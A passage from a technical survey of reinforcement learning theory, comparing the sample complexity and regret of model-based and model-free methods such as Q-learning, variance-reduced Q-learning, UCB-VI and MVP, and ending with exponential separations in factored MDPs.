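Their lower bound uses a problem with four states and at most two actions in each. State 0 gives a reward of 0 at every step forever, and state 3 gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. States 1 and 2 are copies of the machine above, with state 0 as the broken machine. State 2 has one action, and state 1 has two identical actions. For γ = 0.99, the values of states 0 to 3 are 0, 75, 75 and 100.

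Li and colleagues proved that Q-learning, started from zero, has a mean squared error of at least order 1/((1−γ)⁴T) in some state after T rounds, up to logarithmic factors. This holds for any constant step size and for any step size of the form 1/(1+c(1−γ)t) with c > 0. The bound comes from state 2 when the steps are very small or very large, and from state 1 for the steps in between, which work best.

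At γ = 0.99, the extra factor of 1/(1−γ) is 100. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and ε = 1, the fitted table needs on the order of 10¹⁰ samples and Q-learning needs on the order of 10¹². If the hidden constants were equal, a simulator that produces 100,000 samples a second would take about 28 hours to generate enough for the fitted table and 116 days for Q-learning.

This lower bound is specific to one algorithm and covers only the dependence on the horizon, since the numbers of states and actions are fixed. It concerns the estimated values, not the policy. Every policy is optimal in the four-state problem because the only choice is between two identical actions, so the theorem does not show that Q-learning needs more data than the fitted table to find a good policy.

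Li and colleagues also proved an upper bound for Q-learning without a simulator, when the data come from one long run of a fixed policy. This bound keeps the fourth power but replaces SA with 1/μ, where μ is the long-run share of steps spent on the least visited state-action pair. If that pair occurs once in a million steps, 1/μ is a million, even when SA is only 100. The bound also includes a term for the time the run takes to become independent of its starting point.

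### Over-estimation by the maximum

Q-learning's loss comes from the maximum in its target. In state 1 of the four-state problem, both actions have a true value of 75. Suppose that each of the two estimates is equally likely to be 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low, independently of the other. There are four equally likely cases:

| Estimate for action 1 | Estimate for action 2 | Larger estimate |
|---|---|---|
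| 75.2 | 75.2 | 75.2 |
| 75.2 | 74.8 | 75.2 |
| 74.8 | 75.2 | 75.2 |
| 74.8 | 74.8 | 74.8 |

Each estimate is correct on average, but the larger one averages 75.1.

Q-learning uses this larger estimate in its next target. An excess of 0.1 raises the average target by almost 0.1, which raises both estimates and then the next target. If the noise stayed the same size, the larger estimate would settle at an average of 75 + 75 × 0.1 = 82.5. The bias depends on the actions being nearly equal in value. If one action were better by much more than the noise, its estimate would always be larger, and taking the maximum would add no bias.

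A smaller step size η reduces the noise but also makes the initial error fade more slowly. Each round multiplies that error by roughly 1−η(1−γ), so η must be at least of order 1/((1−γ)T) for the error to fade within T rounds. The difference between the two estimates depends mainly on the latest 1/η rounds. Q-learning therefore compares the actions using only a fraction of about 1−γ of its data, which is 1 per cent at γ = 0.99.

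Planning with the fitted table also takes a maximum over noisy estimates, so it too overestimates the value of state 1. But it compares the two actions using all the samples, so the bias is of no larger order than the random error that every method has.

We can estimate the size of the effect by treating the noise as Gaussian. With γ = 0.99 and a constant step size of 0.0001, the larger of the two estimates in state 1 exceeds their average by about 0.017. This excess feeds back through the targets, so the algorithm over-estimates the state's value by about 1.3. State 2 is the same machine with a single action, and the same step size leaves a random error of about 0.26 there and no bias. Both errors shrink as the square root of the step size, so reaching a given accuracy takes about 24 times as many rounds in state 1 as in state 2, and about 240 times as many at γ = 0.999. The ratio grows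 as 1/(1−γ), as in the theorem, although in this example it is smaller than 1/(1−γ).

Researchers had blamed the maximum for Q-learning's errors since the 1990s, and in 2010 Hasselt proposed *double Q-learning* as a remedy. It keeps two tables, using one to choose the best next action and the other to estimate that action's value. Li and colleagues wrote in 2021 that it was still unclear whether double Q-learning provably needs less data than ordinary Q-learning.

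### One action per state

When the policy is fixed, there is effectively one action per state and no maximum to take. Q-learning then becomes *temporal-difference (TD) learning*, with the update

V(s) ← (1−η) V(s) + η [r(s) + γV(s′)]

Li and colleagues proved that TD learning needs on the order of S/((1−γ)³ε²) samples for ε up to 1, and Chen and colleagues extended the result to all larger ε. This matches the minimax bound, so for evaluating a policy, the simplest model-free method needs no more samples than the fitted table, up to logarithmic factors. TD learning requires a suitable step size, but no averaging of the estimates or other refinement.

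In LQR, by contrast, model-free evaluation by LSTD was worse by a factor of n because LSTD could not use the system's linearity. The finite problems here allow any transition probabilities, so they have no such structure that TD learning fails to use. Wainwright cites the LSTD and Q-learning results together as examples of the trade-offs between methods, but their causes differ, since LSTD's loss arises in evaluating a fixed controller and Q-learning's disappears when the policy is fixed.

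### Removing the extra factor

Wainwright's variance-reduced Q-learning keeps the maximum but makes the targets much less noisy. It works in *epochs*, each of which starts from the current best table of Q-values, the reference table Q̄. An epoch has three steps:

1. Draw N next states for every pair, compute the target for each of them from Q̄, and average the results. This gives an accurate average target for every pair.
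2. Run K rounds of Q-learning, starting from Q̄. In each round, draw one new next state for every pair and compute two targets from it, one with the current table Q and one with Q̄. Use the first minus the second, plus the average from step 1, as the target for the update.
3. Make the final table the reference table for the next epoch.

The correction barely changes the target on average, because the second target and the average from step 1 almost cancel. It also removes most of the noise, because the two targets in each round use the same next state. Suppose the largest Q-value for the working machine is 76 in the current table and 75 in the reference table. With γ = 0.99, the ordinary target is 1 + 0.99 × 76 = 76.24 if the machine survives and 1 if it breaks down, a difference of 75.24. The difference between the two targets is 0.99 if the machine survives and 0 if it breaks down. The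 random variation is therefore 76 times smaller, and it shrinks further as the two tables approach each other.

The average in step 1 leaves some error that more rounds in the same epoch would not reduce. Wainwright therefore quadruples N with each new epoch, which halves the error. K stays of order 1/(1−γ)³, up to logarithmic factors.

A direct analysis of this scheme still gives a fourth power of 1/(1−γ) in the worst case, because it accounts for the large errors at the start. Wainwright splits the run into two stages. The first brings the error down to 1/√(1−γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.99, and takes on the order of 1/(1−γ)³ samples per state-action pair. A sharper analysis applies after that, bringing the total to SA/((1−γ)³ε²), up to logarithms. In simulations, the new method converged much like ordinary Q-learning at γ = 0.5 but did clearly better at γ = 0.85.

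The table compares the methods at γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Method | Task | Total samples | Samples per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted table | Q-function or policy | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) | 1 million |
| Q-learning | Q-function | SA/((1−γ)⁴ε²) | 100 million |
| Variance-reduced Q-learning | Q-function | SA/((1−γ)³ε²) | 1 million |
| TD learning | value of a fixed policy | S/((1−γ)³ε²) | 1 million |

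Variance-reduced Q-learning never estimates a transition probability. It stores 3SA numbers: the current table, the reference table and the averages from step 1. For 1,000 states and 10 actions, that is 30,000 numbers, compared with 10 million for a full model. The algorithm is therefore model-free under both the informal definition and the one based on memory, so the extra factor of 1/(1−γ) in ordinary Q-learning is not inherent to model-free methods.

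Wainwright's guarantee is for the Q-function, and a policy that follows an ε-accurate Q-function can fall short of optimal by more than ε, because slightly wrong choices may lose reward at every step. Wainwright credits Sidford and colleagues with solving this problem through a variance-reduced form of value iteration, which also returns an ε-optimal policy at the optimal rate.

The two families have not been shown to be equally sample-efficient at coarse accuracy. For ε = 10 and γ = 0.99, the fitted table needs only on the order of 10,000 samples per pair. Variance-reduced Q-learning, with the settings Wainwright analysed, still uses on the order of a million in every epoch, because K does not depend on ε. Chen and colleagues call it an important open question whether a model-free method can be optimal at every accuracy without giving up its memory advantage.

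## Finite problems that require exploration

Without a simulator, a learner sees only the states that its own actions lead to. It can repeat the same mistake forever if it never collects the data that would reveal the mistake.

Suppose an operator repeatedly takes over a worn machine, like the one in the first section, for two days at a time. Repairing it on the first day and running it on the second earns 1, while running it on both days earns 0.8. The operator knows the rewards but not how each action affects the machine. For an untried action, Chen and colleagues give every next state equal probability in the fitted table. Repairing then appears to be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, and running appears to be worth 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1. The operator runs the machine, finds that it stays worn, and lowers the estimate for running to 0.8, which is correct but still above 0.7. An operator who always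 takes the action that looks best will therefore never try a repair, and will earn 0.2 less every two days than by repairing first.

In general, the learner has K *episodes* of H steps each, so T = KH counts all its steps. Before episode k it chooses a policy πₖ, and its regret is the sum over all episodes of

V*(s) − V^πₖ(s)

where s is the episode's starting state and V* is the value of the best policy. The operator's regret is 200 after 1,000 episodes, and it grows in proportion to K. If regret grows only as √K, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. A learner can then pick one of its K policies at random, and the expected loss of that policy is the regret divided by K. If the regret is √(CK), reaching a loss of ε takes C/ε² episodes, so an extra factor of √H in regret means an extra factor of H in the number of episodes.

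As in the simulator setting, the main theorems assume known rewards between 0 and 1. They also allow transition probabilities to differ from step to step, so the algorithm must learn about SAH combinations of state, action and step.

### The least possible regret

When K is at least SAH, every learner has regret of at least order √(SAH³K) on some problem, which equals √(H²SAT) because T = KH.

Chen and colleagues again use a machine that earns 1 per step until it breaks down, here with a probability of about 1/H per step. At each step, one unknown action lowers this probability by ε/H², and choosing that action every time raises the expected total reward by about ε. Detecting this difference in probability takes about H³/ε² trials. The learner must test A actions on each of about S copies of the machine, and each episode involves only one copy, so the search takes about SAH³/ε² episodes.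 If ε is small enough that the search lasts all K episodes, the learner loses about ε in each, or about √(SAH³K) in total.

### Optimism in a fitted table

Most methods with good regret bounds rely on *optimism*. They choose the action with the highest plausible value instead of the highest estimated value, which favors actions the learner has rarely tried because their values are more uncertain. Lai and Robbins introduced the idea in 1985 for *bandits*, which are problems with a single state.

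Azar, Osband and Munos (2017) applied it to a fitted table in an algorithm called UCB-VI. After each episode, the algorithm updates the observed frequencies and works backwards from the last step, setting

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + (average of V at the next state) + b(s,a)

or H, if that is smaller. The *bonus* b shrinks as the number N of visits to that state and action at that step grows. Before any data arrive, every Q-value is H.

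Suppose the operator uses a first-day bonus of 2/√N. The second day needs no bonus because nothing follows it. The optimistic value of a repair is always at least 1. The optimistic value of running the machine is 0.8 + 2/√N, which falls to 1 when N reaches 100. The operator therefore runs the worn machine on at most about 100 first days and loses at most about 20 in total, however many episodes follow. The bonus in the theorems also contains a logarithmic factor.

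If one action is better than another by Δ, the same calculation gives 4/Δ² wrong choices and a loss of 4/Δ. Chen and colleagues prove a *gap-dependent* bound of this kind for bandits, in which the regret is at most a constant times the sum of 1/Δ over the inferior actions, apart from a logarithm of the number of rounds. The worst-case bound grows as √K because the hardest gap gets smaller as K grows. Bandits have only one state, so there are no transitions to model, and this result does not distinguish model-based from model-free methods.

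The bonuses also limit the regret in general. With high probability, the optimistic values are at least the true optimal values, so the regret is at most the amount by which the learner overestimates the value of its own policies. This overestimate comes mainly from the bonuses along the paths the learner takes, which shrink with each visit.

The simplest bonus is of order √(H²/N), which allows for next-state values anywhere between 0 and H. A sharper bonus uses the estimated variance of the next state's value. As in the simulator setting, these variances add up over an episode under a fixed policy to at most H² on average, rather than H³. For large K, the sharper bonus lowers the regret bound from √(SAH⁴K) to √(SAH³K), which is the lowest possible order.

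### Optimism inside Q-learning

Jin and colleagues put the bonus inside the Q-learning update:

Q(s,a) ← (1−η) Q(s,a) + η [r(s,a) + V(s′) + b]

Their Q-learning algorithm needs no table of transitions, but it uses each next state only once, with the value estimate it has at the time, so it has to give its early, over-optimistic targets less weight as it learns. UCB-VI avoids this difficulty because its fitted table lets it apply its latest value function to every next state it has seen.

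It does this with the learning rate

η = (H+1)/(H+n)

on the nth visit. With H = 10, after 1,000 visits, the 500th target has only about a thousandth of the weight of the newest one.

This rate controls how errors spread from later steps to earlier ones. An error in one target affects every later estimate for the same state and action, and its weights in those estimates add up to 1 + 1/H. Over H steps, errors therefore grow by a factor of at most (1+1/H)^H, which is below 2.72.

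The rate 1/n, which gives a plain average, has no such limit. An error in the first target would have weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which add up to about 7.5 over 1,000 visits. Over ten steps, these factors would multiply to more than 500 million. A constant rate would keep the total weight at 1, but the noise would never average out.

Favouring recent targets makes the estimates noisier. For H = 10 and 1,000 visits, the weighted average is about as noisy as a plain average of 175 targets. In general the variance is larger by a factor of order H, so the simple bonus has to be √(H³/n) instead of √(H²/n). This puts an extra √H in the regret bound, with either kind of bonus:

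| Method | Fitted table | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Simple bonus | √(SAH⁴K) | √(SAH⁵K) |
| Variance-based bonus | √(SAH³K) | √(SAH⁴K) |

The second row holds only for large K. Tu and Recht reported the same comparison in 2019 in terms of T, with regret bounds of about √(H²SAT) with a model and √(H³SAT) without one. (They attribute both bounds to "the model-free case", but the first attribution is a misprint, since that bound belongs to the model-based method of Azar and colleagues.) They pointed out that the bounds do not differ in S or A. For H = 100, the model-free regret bound is 10 times larger, which corresponds to 100 times as many samples. They called it an open question whether the gap in H was fundamental.

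### Reference values

It was not. Zhang, Zhou and Ji (2020) removed the extra factor with a method called *reference-advantage decomposition*. It splits the average that Q-learning has to estimate into two parts:

average of V(s′) = average of V_ref(s′) + average of [V(s′) − V_ref(s′)]

As in variance-reduced Q-learning, the *reference* V_ref is an earlier, fairly accurate estimate, so the difference V − V_ref adds little noise. Once the learner stops changing V_ref, it can safely use a plain average over many visits for the V_ref part. Only the estimate of the difference still has to favour recent data, because V keeps improving.

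Suppose H = 10, the learner has visited a state-action pair 1,000 times, and the next state's value has a standard deviation of 3. The standard error is 0.095 for a plain average and 0.23 for Q-learning's weighted average. Now suppose the reference is good enough that V − V_ref has a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard error is then 0.095 for the first part and 0.023 for the second part, so the total is at most about 0.12.

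A learner with a simulator can draw as many samples as it needs to estimate the reference value function, but without one it has to wait until its own policies have visited the relevant states often enough. Reference-advantage decomposition therefore reaches the optimal regret order √(SAH³K) only after a very large number of episodes.

### Burn-in

The number of episodes before a regret bound reaches the optimal order is its *burn-in*. UCB-VI has one too. In full, its bound is of order

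√(SAH³K) + S²AH³

ignoring logarithms. The second term does not grow with K, but it is the larger of the two until K reaches S³AH³.

With 100 states, 10 actions and 10 steps, the burn-in is 10 billion episodes. After a million episodes, the first term is 1 million, or an average loss of 1 per episode out of a possible 10. The second term is 100 million, but total regret cannot exceed HK, which is 10 million, so the bound gives no information. Ignoring constants, the bound first falls below HK at around 10 million episodes.

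The second term arises because the fitted table and the optimistic values come from the same data, so their errors might be correlated. The proof for UCB-VI replaces the learner's value function with the true optimal one, which does not depend on the data, and bounds the difference between them separately. When data are scarce, this difference is large and the bound on it is loose.

Zhang and co-authors (2023) removed the burn-in with a sharper analysis of a model-based algorithm called MVP. MVP resembles UCB-VI but updates its table for a given state, action and step only when the number of visits to that combination reaches a power of two, so each combination is updated at most 20 times in a million episodes.

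If the schedule of updates were fixed in advance, the two sources of error would be independent, because the table for step h uses only transitions from that step and the values it multiplies use only transitions from later steps. But the schedule depends on the data, so the proof has to cover every possible schedule. Because updates are rare, there are few enough schedules that covering them all worsens the bound by only logarithmic factors.

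Like Q-learning, MVP discards data, because each update uses only the visits since the previous update. But MVP always uses more than a quarter of the visits, so discarding the rest changes only the constant in its bound, whereas in Q-learning, discarding old data adds a factor of order H.

MVP's regret is of order √(SAH³K) or HK, whichever is smaller, for every K. In the example, the bound becomes informative at about SAH = 10,000 episodes instead of 10 million. This again ignores logarithms, which are not small here. Chi and colleagues give the bound as

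√(SAH³K ln⁵(SAHK/δ))

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. With a million episodes and δ = 0.01, the logarithm multiplies the bound by about 4,000, which again takes it far above the maximum possible regret of 10 million. "No burn-in" therefore means that there is no extra power of S, A or H. It does not mean that the theorem gives useful numbers for small samples.

Model-free methods improved over the same period. According to Chen and colleagues, the best known burn-in for a model-free method is SA times a power of H, from a second 2021 paper by Li and other co-authors. This burn-in grows linearly with S, while UCB-VI's grows cubically, so the model-free guarantee takes effect earlier for problems with many states and a short horizon.

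### Problems that never restart

The comparison is less tidy when the learner has one endless run with discounted rewards. He, Zhou and Gu (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs*, adapted UCB-VI to this setting and compared the bounds known at the time:

model-based: √(SAT)/(1−γ)^1.5

model-free: √(SAT)/(1−γ)^2.5

They also proved a lower bound that matches the first upper bound for large T. With γ = 0.99, the two upper bounds differ by a factor of 100 in regret, or 10,000 in samples. In 2023, Ji and Li removed this difference for large T with a model-free method that also uses variance reduction.

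The ranking of the two families was reversed under the older measure, which counts the steps at which the policy is more than ε worse than optimal. In the table that He and colleagues compiled, a model-free method has the best bound for very small ε, SA/((1−γ)³ε²). The best model-based bounds are SA/((1−γ)⁶ε²) and S²A/((1−γ)³ε²), and the second requires a strong assumption about the transitions.

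Both measures have a weakness in this setting because they compare the learner with the best policy from its current state. A learner that ruins its only machine on the first day has almost no regret afterwards, because no policy could do better with a ruined machine. He and colleagues therefore warn that neither kind of guarantee ensures that the learner finds a good policy.

Chen and colleagues report that, as of November 2026, optimal regret without a burn-in is known only for episodic problems whose transition probabilities may change from step to step. The question remains open for both model-based and model-free methods in discounted problems and in episodic problems with the same transition probabilities at every step.

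### Where the comparison stands

In episodic problems with large K, the best model-based and model-free methods both have regret bounds of order √(SAH³K), up to logarithmic factors. The √H gap in 2019 therefore came from the algorithms known at the time.

With fewer episodes, the model-based guarantee is better. MVP is the only method known to have optimal regret for every K, while the best model-free guarantee is optimal only after a burn-in. But nobody has shown that this burn-in is unavoidable. Chen and colleagues point out that UCB-VI's burn-in may be an artefact of the proof, since there is no lower bound for that particular algorithm. The model-free burn-in may also be an artefact of the proof.

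Model-free methods need less memory and computation. The table uses the earlier example of 100 states, 10 actions and 10 steps over a million episodes, ignoring constants.

| Method | Numbers stored | Operations in total |
|---|---|---|
| UCB-VI | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| MVP | 1 million | at most 200 billion |
| Optimistic Q-learning | 10,000 | 100 million |

UCB-VI recomputes its whole plan after every episode, which takes about S²AH operations. MVP recomputes its plan only when it updates its table, which happens at most 200,000 times here. At each step, Q-learning compares A values and changes one entry. Reference values add a few more tables of SAH numbers, but no table of transitions.

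MVP's rare updates also mean that the learner changes its policy less often. Chen and colleagues note that this helps where deploying a new policy is expensive. Jin and colleagues' version of Q-learning, by contrast, can change its policy after every episode.

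## Factored problems and the exponential gap

The guarantees for finite problems all grow with the number of states, which becomes very large when a state consists of many variables. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) uses a standard example from Guestrin, Patrascu and Schuurmans, in which an administrator looks after a network of computers, each either working or failed. With 30 computers there are 2³⁰ states, about a billion. In an arbitrary finite problem of this size, even the best possible method would have to try every action in every state.

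In a *factored* MDP, each variable depends on only a few others. Suppose that a computer's condition tomorrow depends only on its own condition today, the condition of one neighbour, and the administrator's action. Four probabilities per computer then describe the effect of an action, or 120 for the whole network. A table of transitions between whole states would need about 10¹⁸. For a state with m variables, the general form is

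P(x′ | x, a) = P₁(x′₁ | parents of x₁, a) × … × Pₘ(x′ₘ | parents of xₘ, a)

where the *parents* of a variable are the variables that directly influence its next value.

In 1999, Kearns and Koller proved that a learner who knows the parents can learn a factored MDP from a number of samples polynomial in the number of these local probabilities. Their method fits a model. The best Q-function, however, may depend on all the variables at once even when the dynamics factor. Sun and colleagues noted that every earlier sample-efficient algorithm for factored MDPs was model-based, and set out to prove that no model-free algorithm could be sample-efficient for all factored MDPs.

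### A definition based on information

Their definition starts with a finite class G of functions of state and action, which may be candidate Q-functions, candidate policies or both. The *profile* of a state x is the list of values g(x,a) for every g in G and every action a. An algorithm is model-free if it accesses the state only through this profile, whereas a model-based algorithm works with x itself.

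Q-learning satisfies the definition because it uses only Q-values at the current and next states. OLIVE, then the most general model-free algorithm with a guarantee for exploration, also satisfies it. Policy gradient methods need derivatives as well as values, but the learner can compute the derivatives from differences if G contains the policy for slightly larger and smaller settings of each parameter. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the definition excludes some methods usually considered model-free, such as those that estimate how often a policy visits each state and action.

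For a fair comparison, the two learners need similar prior knowledge. The model-based learner receives a class of models that contains the true one. The model-free learner receives the optimal Q-function and policy for every model in that class, including the true one.

### A hidden sequence of three actions

For example, when m = 3, the state in the problem behind the lower bound has three positions, all 0 at the start. The learner chooses − or + three times, and each choice fills the next position. A forced step then compares each position with the corresponding entry in a hidden sequence p. Positions that match keep their values, and the others change to 2. The reward is 1 if the final state contains no 2, and 0 otherwise.

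Each position depends only on its own previous value, the action and the step number, so the problem is factored. The learner knows everything except p, which leaves eight candidate models.

Suppose p is (−, +, +) and the learner tries (+, +, −). The last column of the table shows the values that the eight candidate Q-functions give to the action at each step, listed in the order of their hidden sequences: −−−, −−+, −+−, −++, +−−, +−+, ++− and +++.

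| Step | State | Action | Eight Q-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 0 0 | + | 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 |
| 2 | + 0 0 | + | 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 |
| 3 | + + 0 | − | 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 |
| 4 | + + − | forced | 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 |
| 5 | 2 + 2 | forced | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 |

The model-based learner can infer from the final state that the first and third choices were wrong and the second was right. It can therefore identify p after one trajectory and earn the reward on the next. Any other first attempt would also have revealed p.

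The model-free learner receives only zeros at the end, because the Q-value of a final state is its reward, which is 0 under every candidate model if the state contains a 2. The profile of (2, +, 2) is therefore the same as that of (2, 2, 2). The earlier rows don't help, because they depend on the learner's own actions and not on p. The learner has found out that one sequence fails, and may need six more attempts to identify p by elimination.

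With m = 30, the model-based learner still needs one trajectory to find p, while the model-free learner will try, on average, half of about 1.07 billion sequences.

### The bandit behind the lower bound

To show that no cleverer search would help, Sun and colleagues compare this family of problems with a second one that differs only in the last transition. In the second family, the state stays the same if the learner's sequence matches p. Otherwise every position changes to 2, even the correct ones. This family is not factored, because what happens to one position depends on the others.

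The final state now shows only whether the whole sequence was right. The problem is therefore a bandit with 2ᵐ choices, only one of which is rewarded. Any learner must try a constant fraction of these choices to find the rewarded one reliably.

A given sequence of actions produces the same reward and profiles in both families. After (+, +, −), for example, the first family ends in (2, +, 2) and the second in (2, 2, 2), but both profiles consist of eight zeros. An algorithm that uses only profiles must behave identically in the two families, so the lower bound for the bandit also holds for the factored problem. The horizon H is m + 2, so 2^m is a quarter of 2^H.

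Theorem 2 states the separation in two halves, for a family of at most 2^H models:

- With probability at least 1−δ, a model-based algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best, using a number of trajectories polynomial in H, 1/ε and log(1/δ).
- For any model-free algorithm that uses o(2^H) trajectories, there is a problem in the family on which, with probability at least 1/3, it returns a policy more than 1/2 worse than the best.

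The second half is a family-wide lower bound, unlike Tu and Recht's polynomial gap between particular algorithms.

In the second family, the bandit, a model-based learner also needs on the order of 2ᵐ trajectories. Fitting a model helps in the first family because the final state shows each error separately and the learner knows how to interpret it. Similarly, the plug-in method's advantage in LQR came from knowing that the dynamics were linear.

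### Eliminating models

Most problems do not reveal the true model in a single trajectory. For the general case, Sun and colleagues designed an algorithm that keeps a list of candidate models and repeats four steps:

1. Choose the model on the list with the highest predicted value, and run its best policy.
2. If the average reward is close to the prediction, stop and return this policy.
3. Otherwise, find a step at which the model's predictions fail. Collect more trajectories that follow the policy up to that step and then take a random action.
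4. Compare every remaining model with the observed next states, and remove the models that fit badly.

This is optimism applied to whole models. With high probability the true model stays on the list, so a policy that earns about as much as the highest prediction must be close to optimal.

In the example with m = 3, the first model chosen might have the hidden sequence (+, +, −). It predicts a reward of 1, but the reward is 0, and the failure occurs at the last transition. The first position changed from + to 2, which contradicts the four models whose sequence starts with +. The other two positions rule out three more models, leaving only the true one.

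OLIVE follows almost the same procedure but removes Q-functions instead of models. It checks whether each Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation on the collected data. The function for (+, +, −) has value 1 before the last transition and 0 after it, so it fails. The other seven have value 0 before and after, so they pass. OLIVE therefore removes one candidate, while the model-based algorithm removes seven.

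### Witness rank and Bellman rank

The number of rounds depends on how many different policies the learner must run to rule out all the wrong models. A wrong model may predict correctly in the states one policy reaches and fail only in states another reaches.

For a given step, we can make a table with a row for each model whose policy collects the data and a column for each model being tested. Each entry is the *witnessed model misfit*, the largest difference between the tested model's prediction and the truth over a chosen set of test functions. If this table has rank 5, five well-chosen rows are enough to detect every wrong model, even among billions.

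A second table contains the errors in the Bellman equation that OLIVE checks, and its rank is the *Bellman rank*. A Bellman error is the misfit for one particular test function, the reward plus the tested model's own value for the next state. If the test functions include this one, the misfit is at least as large as the Bellman error. Sun and colleagues define the *witness rank* as the smallest rank of any table whose entries lie between κ times the Bellman errors and the misfits, for some κ between 0 and 1. The table of Bellman errors multiplied by κ meets this condition, so the witness rank is never larger than the Bellman rank.

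We can calculate both ranks for the last transition of the example. Suppose the learner runs sequence q and tests the model with hidden sequence p′. The Bellman error is 1 if q = p′ and 0 otherwise, minus the reward. The table of these errors has rank 7 with eight models and rank 2ᵐ − 1 with m positions. The misfit, measured position by position, does not depend on q, because the tested model is wrong at exactly the positions where p′ differs from p. The rows of its table are all the same, so the witness rank is 1.

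For factored MDPs in general, the misfit is a sum with one term for each combination of a variable, values of its parents, and an action. Each term is the probability that the data-collecting policy produces those parent values, multiplied by the tested model's error in predicting the variable from them. The probability depends only on the row and the error only on the column, so the rank is at most the number of terms. For the network of 30 computers, there are 120 terms for each action.

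This calculation requires a random action at the tested step. If the learner instead used the tested model's best policy, its action could depend on all the variables at once, and the sum would not split this way.

With W for the witness rank, the algorithm needs at most on the order of

H³W²A/(κ²ε²)

trajectories, multiplied by the logarithm of the number of models and test functions. At κ = 1, the bound for OLIVE has the Bellman rank in place of W and the logarithm of the number of Q-functions in place of the other logarithm. Several models can share one Q-function, so the class of models is never smaller than the class of Q-functions and can be much larger. OLIVE can therefore have the better guarantee if the values are simple and the dynamics are complicated. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes value-based elimination as the natural choice when the learner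 has a good class of value functions but not a good class of transition models.

### The polynomial bound and its cost

Theorem 8 applies a version of the algorithm to all factored MDPs with known parents and a known reward function. Ignoring logarithms, the number of trajectories is at most of order

m²L³HA²/ε²

where L is the total number of entries in the local probability tables, counted over all H steps.

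This bound is polynomial but large. In the example with m = 30, L is 30 × 32 × 2 × 16 = 30,720. For ε = 0.5 the bound is about 10¹⁹, ten billion times more than 2³⁰. Ignoring constants, it does not fall below 2ᵐ until m is about 75, so the general guarantee is of little use for problems of moderate size. The separation does not depend on this guarantee, because one trajectory is enough to find p in this family.

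The theorem also bounds only the number of trajectories, not computing time. The algorithm's first step is to find the highest-value model among those remaining, and Sun and colleagues know of no efficient way to do this. Even planning with a single known model is NP-hard for factored MDPs in general. Sun and colleagues leave open whether an efficient version exists, since a hardness result for OLIVE does not carry over to their algorithm. The lower bound does not account for computing time either, although each profile contains at least a billion values when m = 30.

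Later algorithms need fewer samples. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Model-based RL with Optimistic Posterior Sampling*, pick models at random, favoring those that explain the data well and predict a high value. Their bound grows linearly rather than quadratically with the witness rank and has one fewer factor of H. They suggest that the method can handle factored MDPs if it measures how well each model predicts each variable separately. They still assume a planning oracle, which returns the best policy for any model. *Optimistic MLE* (2022), which combines optimism with maximum-likelihood estimation, covers both factored MDPs and problems with low witness rank.

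### How much depends on the function class

Sun and colleagues show that their lower bound needs a small class G. For each position and each of the symbols −, + and 2, they define an artificial reward that is 1 unless the position contains that symbol. They combine these rewards with the original transitions and add the resulting Q-functions to G. For m = 3, this raises the number of models from 8 to 80.

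In the final state (2, +, 2), the three new values for the first position are 1, 1 and 0, so the learner can tell that this position contains a 2. It can read the other positions in the same way and find p after one trajectory. For m = 30, the enlarged class has 91 times as many models as the original, but the logarithm of the number of models, which usually appears in sample bounds, rises only from about 21 to 25.

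They defend the smaller class as the natural one for a lower bound because it contains just enough functions to guarantee that it includes the right answer. But practitioners usually search much richer classes. A neural network can represent many functions that are not the best Q-function of any candidate model, and some of these would distinguish (2, +, 2) from (2, 2, 2). Theorem 2 therefore does not show that Q-learning with a neural network needs 2ᵐ trajectories on this problem.

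A richer class also does not guarantee that a model-free algorithm will use the extra information. The added functions would not help OLIVE, because it tests each Q-function only against that function's own values. It would still remove the original candidates one at a time. The larger class helps only an algorithm that decodes the state from the profile.

Such an algorithm could fit a model to the decoded states and still count as model-free, since the definition restricts only the information the learner receives. In finite problems with a full Q-table, the definition restricts nothing, because the class includes, for every state, a function that is 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else. The profile therefore always identifies the state. Sun and colleagues call their definition "uninteresting" in this setting, where the older definition based on memory is more useful.

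Proposition 4 shows that a model-based learner can also need exponentially many trajectories, even when it knows that its class contains the true model. In the example, there are A actions, and one hidden sequence of H−1 actions earns a reward with probability 0.5 + ε, while every other sequence earns it with probability 0.5. Each attempt gives information about only one sequence, so every algorithm needs on the order of A^(H−1)/ε² trajectories. With two actions, H = 31 and ε = 0.1, that is about 10¹¹. A model-based method therefore needs structure such as a low witness rank in addition to a correct class of models.

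Later papers do not always repeat these conditions. For example, *A General Framework for Sample-Efficient Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says that model-free algorithms cannot solve general problems of low witness rank in polynomial time. Theorem 2 concerns the number of trajectories rather than running time, and it covers only algorithms restricted to the profiles of a particular class.

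### Using the factors during exploration

*Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* (2014) bounds the regret of model-based learning in factored MDPs. For m independent components, each with S states and A actions, the regret bound after T steps is of order mS√(AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. This is within a factor of √S of the lower bound. The total number of states, Sᵐ, appears in neither bound.

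When variables influence one another, the regret bound in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (2020) grows as the square root of the number of combinations of parent values and actions for a single variable. In the network of computers, each variable has four combinations of parent values for each action, compared with a billion states for the whole network.

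These results assume that the learner knows the parents of each variable. *Oracle-Efficient Regret Minimization in Factored MDPs with Unknown Structure* (2020) removes this assumption, but its regret bound grows with the number of possible sets of parents. If each variable has two parents among 30 candidates, there are 435 possible sets.

Some experiments show a similar benefit from learning parts of a problem separately. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) studies tasks in which the reward depends on past events, such as visiting rooms in the right order. An automaton tracks progress through the task. The algorithm QR-Max learns the environment's dynamics once and reuses them at every stage, while R-MAX relearns them for each stage. In 15 configurations of a simulated office, with 30 runs each, QR-Max needed roughly a tenth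 as many steps as R-MAX when neither was given the automaton. Both needed far fewer steps than the two versions of Q-learning tested.

### Q-learning with known factors

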